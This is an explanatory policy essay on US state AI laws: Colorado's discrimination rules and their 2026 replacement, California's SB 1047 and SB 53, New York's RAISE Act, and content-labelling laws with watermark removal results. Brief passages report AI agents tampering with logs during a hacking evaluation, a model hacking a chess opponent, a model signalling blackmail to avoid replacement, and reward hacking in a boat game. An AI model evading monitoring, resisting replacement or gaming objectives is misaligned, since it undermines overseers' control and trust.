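Suppose a Denver retailer with 300 employees buys software that scores job applicants, and interviews those with the highest scores. In one year, 600 men and 400 women apply. For its annual review, the retailer counts how many men and how many women it interviewed. The vendor then reruns the scoring without using gaps in employment history as an input.

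| | Men | Women | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | |
| Interviewed | 180 (30%) | 72 (18%) | 60% |
| Interviewed if the software ignores career gaps | 160 (27%) | 92 (23%) | 86% |

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1970s federal hiring guidelines, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's is a sign of adverse impact. Colorado's Act set no such threshold, so a ratio of 60% would have been a warning but not automatically a violation. Chance is an unlikely explanation here, because if sex made no difference, a gap this wide would arise about once in 50,000 such years. With a tenth as many applicants, similar rates could easily arise by chance, so a small employer's review would often be inconclusive.

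The retailer can do this calculation only if it knows applicants' sex, which many employers ask for on a voluntary form. The Act also protected people from discrimination based on genetic information and reproductive health. Employers have good reasons not to ask about either, so hardly any could do the same calculation for these characteristics.

The rerun suggests that the software had learned to mark down career gaps, which more women than men have, often because they were raising children. The retailer's impact assessment would have to describe this risk and the steps taken to reduce it. The risk does not by itself make the original scoring unlawful, because an employer can usually defend a criterion that the job requires. But the retailer's defence looks weak, because an old career gap is little evidence of whether someone can run a till.

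If the retailer concluded that the software had discriminated, it had 90 days to tell the state attorney general. Once the vendor received a credible report from the retailer, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every other customer it knew of. The duty to warn other customers may have been the Act's most useful provision, because they were probably using the same faulty scoring.

A rejected applicant could see the main reasons, correct a mistaken employment date and appeal. But a reviewer who sees only one woman's file, with its four-year gap, may well agree with the software. The pattern is visible only when someone compares the outcomes of all 1,000 applicants. Individual rights therefore work well for correcting wrong facts about a person, but much less well for detecting an unfair rule that the software has applied accurately.

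### Where the focus on discrimination came from

Colorado legislators had been arguing about biased software for three years. Alongside their survey of state legislators, Jacobson and colleagues studied two earlier Colorado laws. One, passed in 2021, required insurers to test their pricing algorithms for unfair discrimination and report the results. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for the bill. Those who opposed it or wanted drastic changes included ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce. No academics testified. Legislators debated how much racial bias there was in insurance and whether AI added to it, then passed the bill on a party-line vote.

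A year later the legislature paused purchases of facial recognition software by police and public schools. All six academics who testified supported the bill, and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from Clearview AI, the software's best-known vendor. Some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for this one. The debate covered other problems besides racial bias, and the software's users did not consistently support its developers. An association of police chiefs favoured a pause on new purchases until there were rules, while the head of the Colorado Information Sharing Consortium argued that the technology could improve public safety if used under reasonable laws.

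The 2024 Act built on the insurance law by treating insurers already subject to that law as compliant. The sponsors' motives also fit this history. In his signing letter, quoted by The Hill, Polis thanked them for their "interest in preventing discrimination".

The bill was broader in committee. The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Senate Judiciary Amendment L 001* (2024) still defined "synthetic digital content" and mentioned general-purpose models. Legislators later dropped both terms. The idea of AI as an imitator remained only in a duty to tell consumers that they were dealing with an AI system, unless this was obvious.

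Colorado's legislators copied much of the law's detail. Their definition of AI follows the OECD's, although it leaves out autonomy, and their exceptions for "narrow procedural" tasks and for software that detects departures from past decisions closely match the EU Act's. But they chose to build their duty of care around discrimination alone, whereas the EU Act's high-risk rules also cover safety and other rights.

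### What fell outside

The Act didn't cover the use of a model to write malware, because the model makes no consequential decision about a consumer. It also didn't cover anything like the PocketOS deletion. The developer of a general-purpose model had few duties until someone gave the model a role in such a decision, and even then the developer's duty of care extended only to "intended and contracted uses". The Act didn't address loss of control. It also exempted most research and testing before release, which would probably have included the evaluation in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

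Even in hiring, the duty of care would not have covered software that rejected good applicants at random, in equal proportions from every group. Rejected applicants could appeal, but nobody had to find out how often the software was wrong.

One defence of the law's narrow scope is that a law aimed at one documented harm doesn't need to cover others. In 2024, courts and employers had decades of experience judging discrimination, but nobody had comparable experience judging whether a model might escape its operators' control. A bill covering both risks would have needed two sets of experts and attracted two sets of opponents. Colorado has since addressed conversational chatbots in a separate law, HB 26-1263.

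This defence is mostly right, but it justifies the Act's reputation less well. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) called the Act's rules the most far-reaching on AI in the country, and legislators who believe they have already regulated AI may be slow to return to it. Companies also had to write the impact assessments anyway, so a question about security would have added little work.

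### The lawsuit and the replacement

Technology groups, including the Consumer Technology Association, urged Polis to reject the bill. He signed it "with reservations" and hoped industry and others would help "fine tune" it before it took effect. In December 2024, BSA, a software industry group, sent legislators a marked-up copy of the law with a new definition of "high-risk" (BSA, 2024). A bill that failed in 2025 would have removed the duty of care. The legislature instead moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026.

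In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Act. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, xAI argued that developing a model is an "expressive act", and that a duty to prevent bias would therefore force the company to change what it expresses. This is a different conception of AI, as speech, and it fits a chatbot that discusses politics better than a score used to decide who gets an interview.

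The federal Justice Department joined the case with a different argument, that the Act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences between groups while exempting some efforts to increase diversity. The law firm Proskauer quotes the department's claim that companies would have to use race and sex when building their models.

The Denver retailer needs to know applicants' sex to find the gap in interview rates. But once the vendor removes career gaps from the scoring, the software applies the same rule to every applicant without using their sex. The vendor made that change because of its effect on women, and the department objects to a law that compels such choices. The exemption for diversity efforts was easier to challenge.

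No court decided the question. Cole's *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* reports that the state attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed not to enforce the Act on the afternoon that the department moved to join the case. About three weeks later, Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaces the Act and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

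| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI systems | "Automated decision-making technology" |
| Required role in the decision | Assists and is capable of altering the outcome | More than a trivial factor, and affects the outcome |
| Duty of care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | None |
| Risk programme, impact assessment, annual review | Deployers | None |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Main reasons, and how the system contributed | Plain description within 30 days, with more on request |
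| Correction | Wrong personal data | Wrong personal data, but not scores or predictions |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If "commercially reasonable" |

The new law is weaker only in some respects. It covers any technology that applies computation to personal data to help make a decision about someone, so an old-fashioned scoring formula can count. It also defines human review as review by someone who is trained, considers the underlying evidence, has the power to overturn the decision, and does not simply default to the software's output. By comparison, California's new rules apply only where software makes a significant decision without real human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

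PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the revision as a shift from the technology to its real-world outcomes. That is true of individual refusals, which now trigger most of a deployer's duties. But the new law no longer requires anyone to look for gaps between groups, such as the one in the retailer's table. The retailer would post a notice, explain each rejection and offer a review, but it might never count its interviews by group.

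It would still have a reason to count them. The new law confirms that developers and deployers can be liable under existing discrimination law, divides fault between them, and generally voids contracts that shift one party's liability to the other. A cautious company will test its software to avoid losing a lawsuit, but a less cautious one may prefer not to test, since the results could become evidence against it.

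The final rules were still pending in early December 2026. The attorney general's department published a draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months to comply and complained that the department had not estimated the costs (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The department had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Consumer groups, including EPIC, wanted stronger rules. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needed 0.4 of an employee.

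### Whether legislators changed their minds

There is little sign that the sponsors stopped believing that software can discriminate. Senator Robert Rodriguez, a Democrat, led both the 2024 bill and its replacement in the Senate, and the two representatives who led the 2024 bill in the House co-sponsored the replacement. The replacement covers nearly the same decisions but drops legal services. It also has a section on who pays when software discriminates, which the sponsors would have had no reason to write if they thought this could not happen.

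Federal pressure probably explains some of the timing, and it gave legislators a good reason to drop the duty of care and the exemption for diversity efforts. But a bill that failed in 2025, a year before xAI sued, would also have removed that duty. Nor does the equal-protection argument explain why human review is limited to what is "commercially reasonable". Cost and industry pressure explain that limit and the loss of the risk programmes much better. Polis had worried about the burden on innovation since 2024, and the law firm Jenner & Block describes Weiser as already sceptical of the Act.

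Idaho's legislature made a similar choice in 2019, when it dropped a bias test for pretrial software and kept a disclosure rule. Jacobson and colleagues found that transparency tends to attract support from both parties, while racial equity divides them. The Colorado votes fit that pattern. According to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*, the 2024 Act passed the House 41 to 22, with most Republicans against it. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes broad bipartisan support for the 2026 version, which kept the explanations and dropped the requirement to look for bias.

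## California's move from shutdown duties to published safety plans

California made a trade similar to Colorado's, but over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, hire an independent auditor every year and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it. Exactly a year later, on 29 September 2025, he signed SB 53, which mainly requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both bills, so it is easier than usual to check whether his idea of AI changed along with the safeguards.

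### Danger before anyone chooses a use

Unlike the EU's high-risk rules and Colorado's law, Wiener's bills apply before anyone has chosen a use for a model. Wiener (2024) wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that developers would have to test for "a narrow class of extraordinarily harmful, hazardous capabilities". If a developer found any, it would need to take reasonable precautions before release; otherwise, it would have little more to do.

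Wiener wanted to cover only risks well beyond those people can already create with a search engine. That would exclude instructions for an ordinary bomb but include help designing a new biological weapon. On this view it makes sense to put the duty on the developer, because people seeking a weapon won't complete an impact assessment, and only the developer can test a model before other people have it.

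SB 1047 was a precaution against dangerous capabilities that Wiener, its sponsor, thought AI might develop. He wrote that existing models did not have them, that the next generation probably would not either, and that frontier models might never have them.

The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection sounded more worried. Their 2024 briefing for members, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, praises the bill as a strong framework against a loss of control that might end in human extinction. A few pages later it presents quite another idea of AI, describing it as "not fundamentally different from other computer functions". The same sentence appears in the committee's 2025 analysis of SB 53, so it is probably stock text that nobody reconsidered.

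### The two bills compared

The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as it reached the governor, with its *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as he signed it.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training compute | Over 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the main duties | All developers of covered models | Those with annual revenue over $500 million |
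| Safety plan | Written before training, and adequate to meet a duty of reasonable care | Published; describes the developer's own approach, which it must follow |
| Testing | Assess whether the model could cause critical harm; keep records that let others repeat the tests | Describe how it assesses catastrophic risk; publish summaries of results |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
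| Cybersecurity | Reasonable protection, including against sophisticated attackers | Describe how it secures unreleased model weights |
| Full shutdown | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None, but it must disclose how far outsiders took part in assessments |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
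| Whistleblowers protected | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

Under SB 1047, a court could have found a developer's safety plan inadequate even if the developer had followed it. SB 53 also requires a plan, in which a large developer describes how it approaches ten subjects, including how it sets danger thresholds and responds to incidents. California can penalise the developer for breaking its plan or lying about it, but not for writing an unambitious one. This gives cautious developers a reason to promise little. Publication partly counters that incentive, because researchers and rivals can compare plans, and a developer that materially changes its plan must publish the new version and justify the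 change within 30 days.

SB 1047 defined "full shutdown" as stopping a model's training, the model itself, and every copy or modified version that the developer controlled. The developer would have had to say in advance when it would do this and consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Cloud companies would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers with enough computing power to train a covered model. The shutdown duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, because Wiener had limited it to models in the developer's possession.

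SB 1047's penalties were much larger. A developer that had spent $200 million on training compute could have faced a penalty of $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for another, compared with $1 million under SB 53. But SB 1047's penalties would have applied only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53's penalties can apply to a late report, so the weaker law is easier to enforce in this respect.

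### Why the bills count operations, and where the count fails

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer performs to train a model. It is a practical trigger for legal duties because a developer can estimate it beforehand. SB 1047 needed such a trigger because several of its duties began before training, when there was no model to test. Compute also gives some indication of a model's ability. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) attributes most progress in AI to increases in the resources that developers use for training.

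Still, it is only a stand-in. Suppose four developers each train one model, and all four models are equally good at breaking into power stations. 10^18 operations cost $1 at first and $0.75 a year later.

| Model | Operations | Training cost | Developer's revenue | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, from a large company | 1.2 × 10^26 | $120 million | $2 billion | Covered | All duties |
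| B, the same method a year later | 1.2 × 10^26 | $90 million | $2 billion | Not covered | All duties |
| C, from a start-up | 1.2 × 10^26 | $120 million | $20 million | Covered | Basic duties |
| D, from a more efficient method | 0.8 × 10^26 | $80 million | $2 billion | Not covered | Not covered |

Model B falls outside SB 1047 only because computing got cheaper. R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* raised this objection, noting that a competitor could train a model six months after a regulated one and face no regulation. SB 53 fixed the problem by dropping the training-cost test, but its revenue test created a different gap. Model C's developer must report incidents and publish basic facts about the model but needn't write a safety plan. Neither bill covers model D.

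Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, poses a harder problem. Under SB 1047, someone who fine-tuned another company's covered model would have become responsible for the result only after using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending over $10 million; otherwise, the original developer would have stayed responsible. In its 2024 analysis, the Assembly committee doubted that this was workable. OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of text). By comparison, leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens.

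Training a model with 10^26 operations on 13 trillion tokens takes about 7.7 × 10^12 operations per token. At that rate, fine-tuning on 200,000 tokens would take about 1.5 × 10^18 operations, or about one 20-millionth of the threshold. A change in behaviour isn't necessarily dangerous, but a developer that had published its model would have been answerable for modifications it couldn't see, made by people it didn't know.

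This was the best argument of those who feared for open models, which anyone can download and alter. A letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024) predicted that developers would stop releasing them in response. It also objected to "kill switches", but that objection is less convincing because the shutdown duty ended once a model left the developer's control.

A compute threshold can also become outdated. The committee estimated that the most advanced models in mid-2024 had used about a tenth of the compute specified in SB 1047. The EU's stricter rules begin at roughly the amount those models had used. The committee thought a model of that size might one day prove dangerous, or that models ten times larger might turn out harmless. SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the compute figures from 2027, with approval from a new Board of Frontier Models. Under SB 53, the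 Department of Technology can recommend changes, but only the legislature can enact them. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

### The veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

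Newsom's complaint about context rests on a view of AI as a decision system, much as Colorado's law did. That view is reasonable for software that sorts loan applications but works badly for weapons, because someone seeking help with a pathogen can use the same chat window as someone seeking a recipe, and no regulator would list a chat window as a high-risk environment. His complaint about small models is stronger, because there he accepts that the danger lies in what a model can do and correctly notes that compute is an imperfect measure of it. But the obvious remedy would be to regulate more models, which is hard to reconcile with his worry about curtailing innovation.

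In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener summed up Newsom's veto message as saying that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He called it absurd to suggest that the bill had no empirical basis, and said he would have welcomed the governor's comments while there was still time to amend the bill.

SB 53 supports Wiener's view. It has the same compute threshold as SB 1047, includes no test of the context in which a model is used, and requires less of small developers. If the objections in the veto message had been decisive, Newsom should have vetoed SB 53 too. The main change was in how much the bill required of companies.

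Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the opponents of SB 1047, and Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters. Wiener had already removed a proposed Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury that August in response to industry advice, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Assembly then passed the bill by 48 votes to 16. This was short of the 54 votes needed to override a veto, so any new bill would have to be one Newsom was willing to sign.

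### The expert report and the cuts of September 2025

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 quotes at length from the report, which came out in June 2025. Like Wiener in 2024, the working group recommended concentrating on risks that earlier technology didn't pose. It wanted developers to disclose their risks and safeguards, and cited the example of tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about lung cancer. It also favoured mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users.

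The experts took seriously the idea of AI as an agent. They warned that sufficiently capable systems may learn to deceive people and get around safety mechanisms, and they wanted oversight of testing inside companies as well as of released models.

Wiener used the report to build SB 53. The version that the committee considered in July 2025 was stronger than the final law. It would have required independent audits from 2030, and the attorney general could have updated the definition of a large developer. Then came the amendments of 5 September, which the committee says narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the full Assembly, lists thirteen changes. Among other things, they:

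- removed the audits;
- replaced the attorney general's power to update the law's scope with the Department of Technology's recommendations;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million;
- took contractors out of the whistleblower protections;
- made developers' assessments of risks from internal use confidential;
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

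Some of these cuts went against the report that the bill was supposed to implement. The committee notes that the audits that were cut had matched the experts' emphasis on independent evaluation. The law also doesn't protect contractors, which leaves out many of the outsiders whom companies hire to find a model's weaknesses by attacking it.

The experts had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer of an influential model. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted this passage to Wiener and asked for a law based on a model's risk. Their point was fair, but they were also asking for lower penalties, less reporting and 60 days to correct violations. Anthropic, by contrast, supported SB 53. It praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, and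 wrote that the new requirements would formalise what it and several rivals were already doing.

### What counts as a catastrophe, and what a company must report

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of these things:

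- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

In its weapons item, the definition treats the model as a hazardous thing that a person misuses, while in the other two items the model acts by itself. The definition excludes risks from information that people can already get elsewhere in much the same form, and the law doesn't count a fall in a company's share value as damage.

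The law also applies to models that companies use only internally, which fits the idea that the danger starts before release. A large developer's plan must cover the risks of internal use, including a model circumventing oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. SB 1047 would have gone further by banning internal use of models with unreasonable risks, except for training and evaluation.

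Developers must report "critical safety incidents", a category much narrower than these fears would suggest. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if this leads to death or injury. It also covers a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

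If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in California, SB 53 wouldn't require the developer to report the theft until someone was hurt. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. An agent that escaped and stole $900 million from bank accounts would also fall outside SB 53's list of reportable incidents unless it had injured someone or deceived its developer. Only the deception item can easily give early warning, because it doesn't require anyone to have been harmed.

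Under that item, the agents' reported attempts to interfere with their logs during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face could well count as deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. The exception for tests probably wouldn't apply, because OpenAI's evaluation was meant to measure hacking, not deceit. But the company would still have to conclude that the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it makes that judgment before anyone else does. The attack more easily fits the wording of SB 1047, under which a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" would have been enough if that behavior demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

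### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, which also required large developers to have safety plans and report incidents. According to the California committee's comparison, it was stricter than SB 53 in several ways. Developers had 72 hours to report an incident, whistleblower protection extended to contractors, and penalties were as high as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Unlike SB 53, it did not require reports on released models or include a procedure for reviewing its definitions.

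Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amendments lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They kept the 72-hour deadline and added an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, so the Act is still somewhat stronger than SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both states cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million late in the process, which suggests that legislators did not derive the amount from their beliefs about AI.

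### Bargaining explains the weaker safeguards better than belief

SB 53 mostly describes the danger of frontier models in terms no milder than SB 1047's, which suggests that Wiener and his colleagues had not come to see the models as less dangerous. SB 1047's findings concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks and mention human control only in general terms. SB 53's findings explicitly mention "loss of control", and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading control, which SB 1047's definition of critical harm had not listed separately. The threshold for a catastrophe was more than 100 deaths in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, and 50 deaths or serious injuries in the final law. The property damage threshold, however, rose from $500 million in SB 1047 to $1 billion in SB 53.

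Committee staff were also reading more about misbehaving models. Their 2025 analysis describes how Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive, trained a system to play a boat-racing game. The system could score more points by circling a harbour, hitting other boats and catching fire than by winning. The analysis also cites experiments in which models cheated at chess by hacking their opponent or indicated an intent to blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement. The bill under analysis had no shutdown duty and, by then, no audit requirement.

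Another explanation credits legislators with more consistency, but it fits only the bill that Wiener introduced in 2025, not the September amendments. Legislators may have believed that the hazard is real but poorly understood, and that the state should collect information before it dictates safeguards. This is roughly the view in SB 53's findings, and the working group held it too. It would be a sensible position on a technology that changes every few months, and it would explain why the original bill concentrated on disclosure. But several of the September amendments reduced the information that the state or the public would get. They dropped provisions for audits, incident reports about stolen weights and warnings from contractors, which a legislature that wanted evidence above all would have kept.

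Wiener's own views about regulation had limited the safeguards from the start. In his 2024 letter, he said that he personally rejected licences, automatic liability for damage and lawsuits by members of the public because he wanted a "light touch" law. Before most of the bargaining took place, he was already worried about catastrophe but unwilling to impose the strictest remedies. His idea of AI helps to explain which models the bills cover and why they deal with internal use and deception at all, but it does little to explain whether a violation should cost $1 million or $60 million.

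Senator Scott Wiener may also have decided that enforceable commitments were better than another veto. In his reply to the veto, he complained that nobody can enforce the industry's voluntary commitments and that they seldom serve the public well. A later statement from his office presents SB 53 as putting those commitments into law. Companies still write most of the commitments, but they can now face a penalty for breaking one.

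### The choice before Congress

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues against applying it nationwide. The group expects that, without routine compliance checks, enforcement will rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. This criticism is sound and follows directly from the removal of the audits.

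Federal proposals from 2026 include the Great American AI Act, the FRONTIER Act, a bill for an AI Safety Board and a Senate draft with a duty of care. A duty of care is closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, because a court can decide that a company's precautions were too weak, regardless of what the company promised in its published plan. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill has the same compute threshold as California's law but would have the government do the testing.

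The federal choice matters in California because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's, if the federal rule is at least as strict. A federal law that overrode state laws without imposing an equivalent duty could therefore reduce Californians' protection. Any federal bill still pending in January 2027 will lapse, along with the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

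## Laws against mistaking AI for a person or a real recording

While Wiener was writing bills about catastrophe, Josh Becker, another Bay Area Democrat in the California Senate, wrote the AI Transparency Act of 2024, SB 942, which covers synthetic images, video and audio. In 2025 he was a joint author of SB 243, on companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends, confidants or partners. Both laws treat AI as an imitation of something real and rely heavily on telling people what they are looking at or talking to. That works better for video than for chatbots, because many people who become attached to a chatbot already know what it is.

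### California's hidden label

Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) describes the dangers he had in mind: someone faking a recording of a candidate before an election, or cloning a relative's voice to get money out of an older person.

The Act's main duties began on 2 August 2026, and the legislature rewrote many of them eight weeks later in SB 1000, which took effect immediately. Under the new text, published by CalMatters, anyone who makes a generative AI system that the public can use in California must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio the system creates or alters, except when the changes are minor, such as cropping. The disclosure contains the provider's name, the system and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. It must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", though the whole duty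 applies only as far as technically feasible. The provider must also offer a free tool that reads the disclosure.

Before SB 1000, California's AI transparency law covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that the rewrite also ended the provider's duty to offer users a visible label. This is a limited loss, because users could decline the label and a forger would have done so. But a hidden label helps only viewers who are suspicious enough to check for it. According to CalMatters' *AB 853*, large platforms will have to show provenance data, which records where content came from and who changed it, from 1 January 2027.

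The tool only has to detect its own provider's output. A voter with a suspicious clip might therefore have to try several companies' tools, and even if none of them flagged the clip, it could still be fake.

The Act's duties also don't cover text, although its definition of generative AI includes systems that write. An AI-written phishing email therefore doesn't have to carry a mark, even though Becker lists phishing among the scams that worry him. The definition of AI mentions varying "autonomy", but nothing else in the Act depends on it.

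### The EU adds text and visible labels

The EU's reasons are close to Becker's. *Recital 133* of the AI Act, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, mentions fraud, impersonation and consumer deception. The European Commission's *Article 50* requires the provider of a generator to mark its output in a machine-readable form, and the deployer to tell people when they are seeing a deepfake.

| | California | EU |
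|---|---|---|
| Content the provider must mark | Images, video, audio | Images, video, audio, text |
| Visible label | None | Deepfakes, and text on matters of public interest that no editor has reviewed |
| Checking tool | Free, for the provider's own output | Providers must make detection possible; a voluntary code asks for a free tool |
| Some exemptions | Video games; assistive technology until 2029 | Standard editing; source code |
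| Penalty | $5,000 per violation, or $50,000 for falsely presenting a system as assistive technology; each day is a new violation | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

Article 50 also requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. Under the European Union's guidelines, an agent must also disclose whom it is acting for. If it phones a restaurant to book a table, it should tell the person who answers that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is calling.

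The requirement to label deepfakes visibly has a large gap. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, someone who makes a deepfake for personal reasons and posts it on social media isn't a deployer, so they don't have to label it. A fraudster who earns a regular income from cloned voices seems to count as a deployer, but is unlikely to comply.

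Copying explains part of the resemblance between the two laws. The experts who led the EU's work on marking credit California's Act with an "instrumental role" in their negotiations, and Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* reports that California timed its law's start to coincide with the EU's. Becker called the disclosure a "nutrition list", much as Blumenthal had asked for "nutrition labels" in 2023. The legislators probably borrowed from each other because they shared the same worry.

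The EU experts' work became a voluntary code in June 2026 (European Commission, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). The Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, including Meta, which had refused to sign the code for general-purpose models. One reason may be that companies that already marked AI content had less to change. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI among Google's partners on its watermark, SynthID.

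### How marks work, and how they come off

The code calls for two kinds of mark on most content. The first is signed metadata, a record attached to the file. The generator records what it made and when, computes a short number from the record and the content, and signs that number with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if anyone has changed the content or the record.

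TechInformed explains that C2PA, the main industry standard for recording where a file came from, exposes tampering with the record but doesn't prevent its removal. A screenshot doesn't carry the record, and platforms can lose it too. *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that The Washington Post posted a synthetic video with such a record on eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it wasn't real.

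The second kind of mark, a watermark, is part of the content. In an image, the generator shifts many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a detector recognises. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of several watermarks, including one called RivaGAN. Conventional attacks removed RivaGAN from no more than 3% of images, but adding noise to the images and having a generative model redraw them removed it from 93–99%. In a 2024 contest to strip watermarks from images, the winning team removed 95.7% of them with little loss of quality, according to *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad and colleagues, 2025).

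In text, the watermark is in the choice of words. One common method uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each token, and the generator favours one half. A person writing without the key would use the favoured half about 50% of the time. If a marked passage of 200 tokens uses it 70% of the time, the chance of ordinary writing scoring as high is below one in 100 million. For a 50-token passage with the same share, the chance is about one in 300, so a school that checked every short homework answer would soon accuse an innocent pupil.

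The EU code exempts text under 200 tokens because watermarks in it are too unreliable. Even above that length, providers may restrict their text detectors to verified experts such as researchers and fact-checkers. Paraphrasing increases the length needed for detection. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023), after people heavily paraphrased watermarked text, the detector needed 800 tokens on average to find the watermark at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. A detector might therefore still find the watermark in a paraphrased essay, but probably not in a paraphrased email. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), some users also feared that watermarks would make AI prose worse, but experts rejected that claim.

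Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the code's drafters ask for two methods, metadata and a watermark, because they accepted that no single method is reliable enough. Using both helps because a screenshot removes the metadata but usually leaves the watermark. However, redrawing the picture with another model can remove both.

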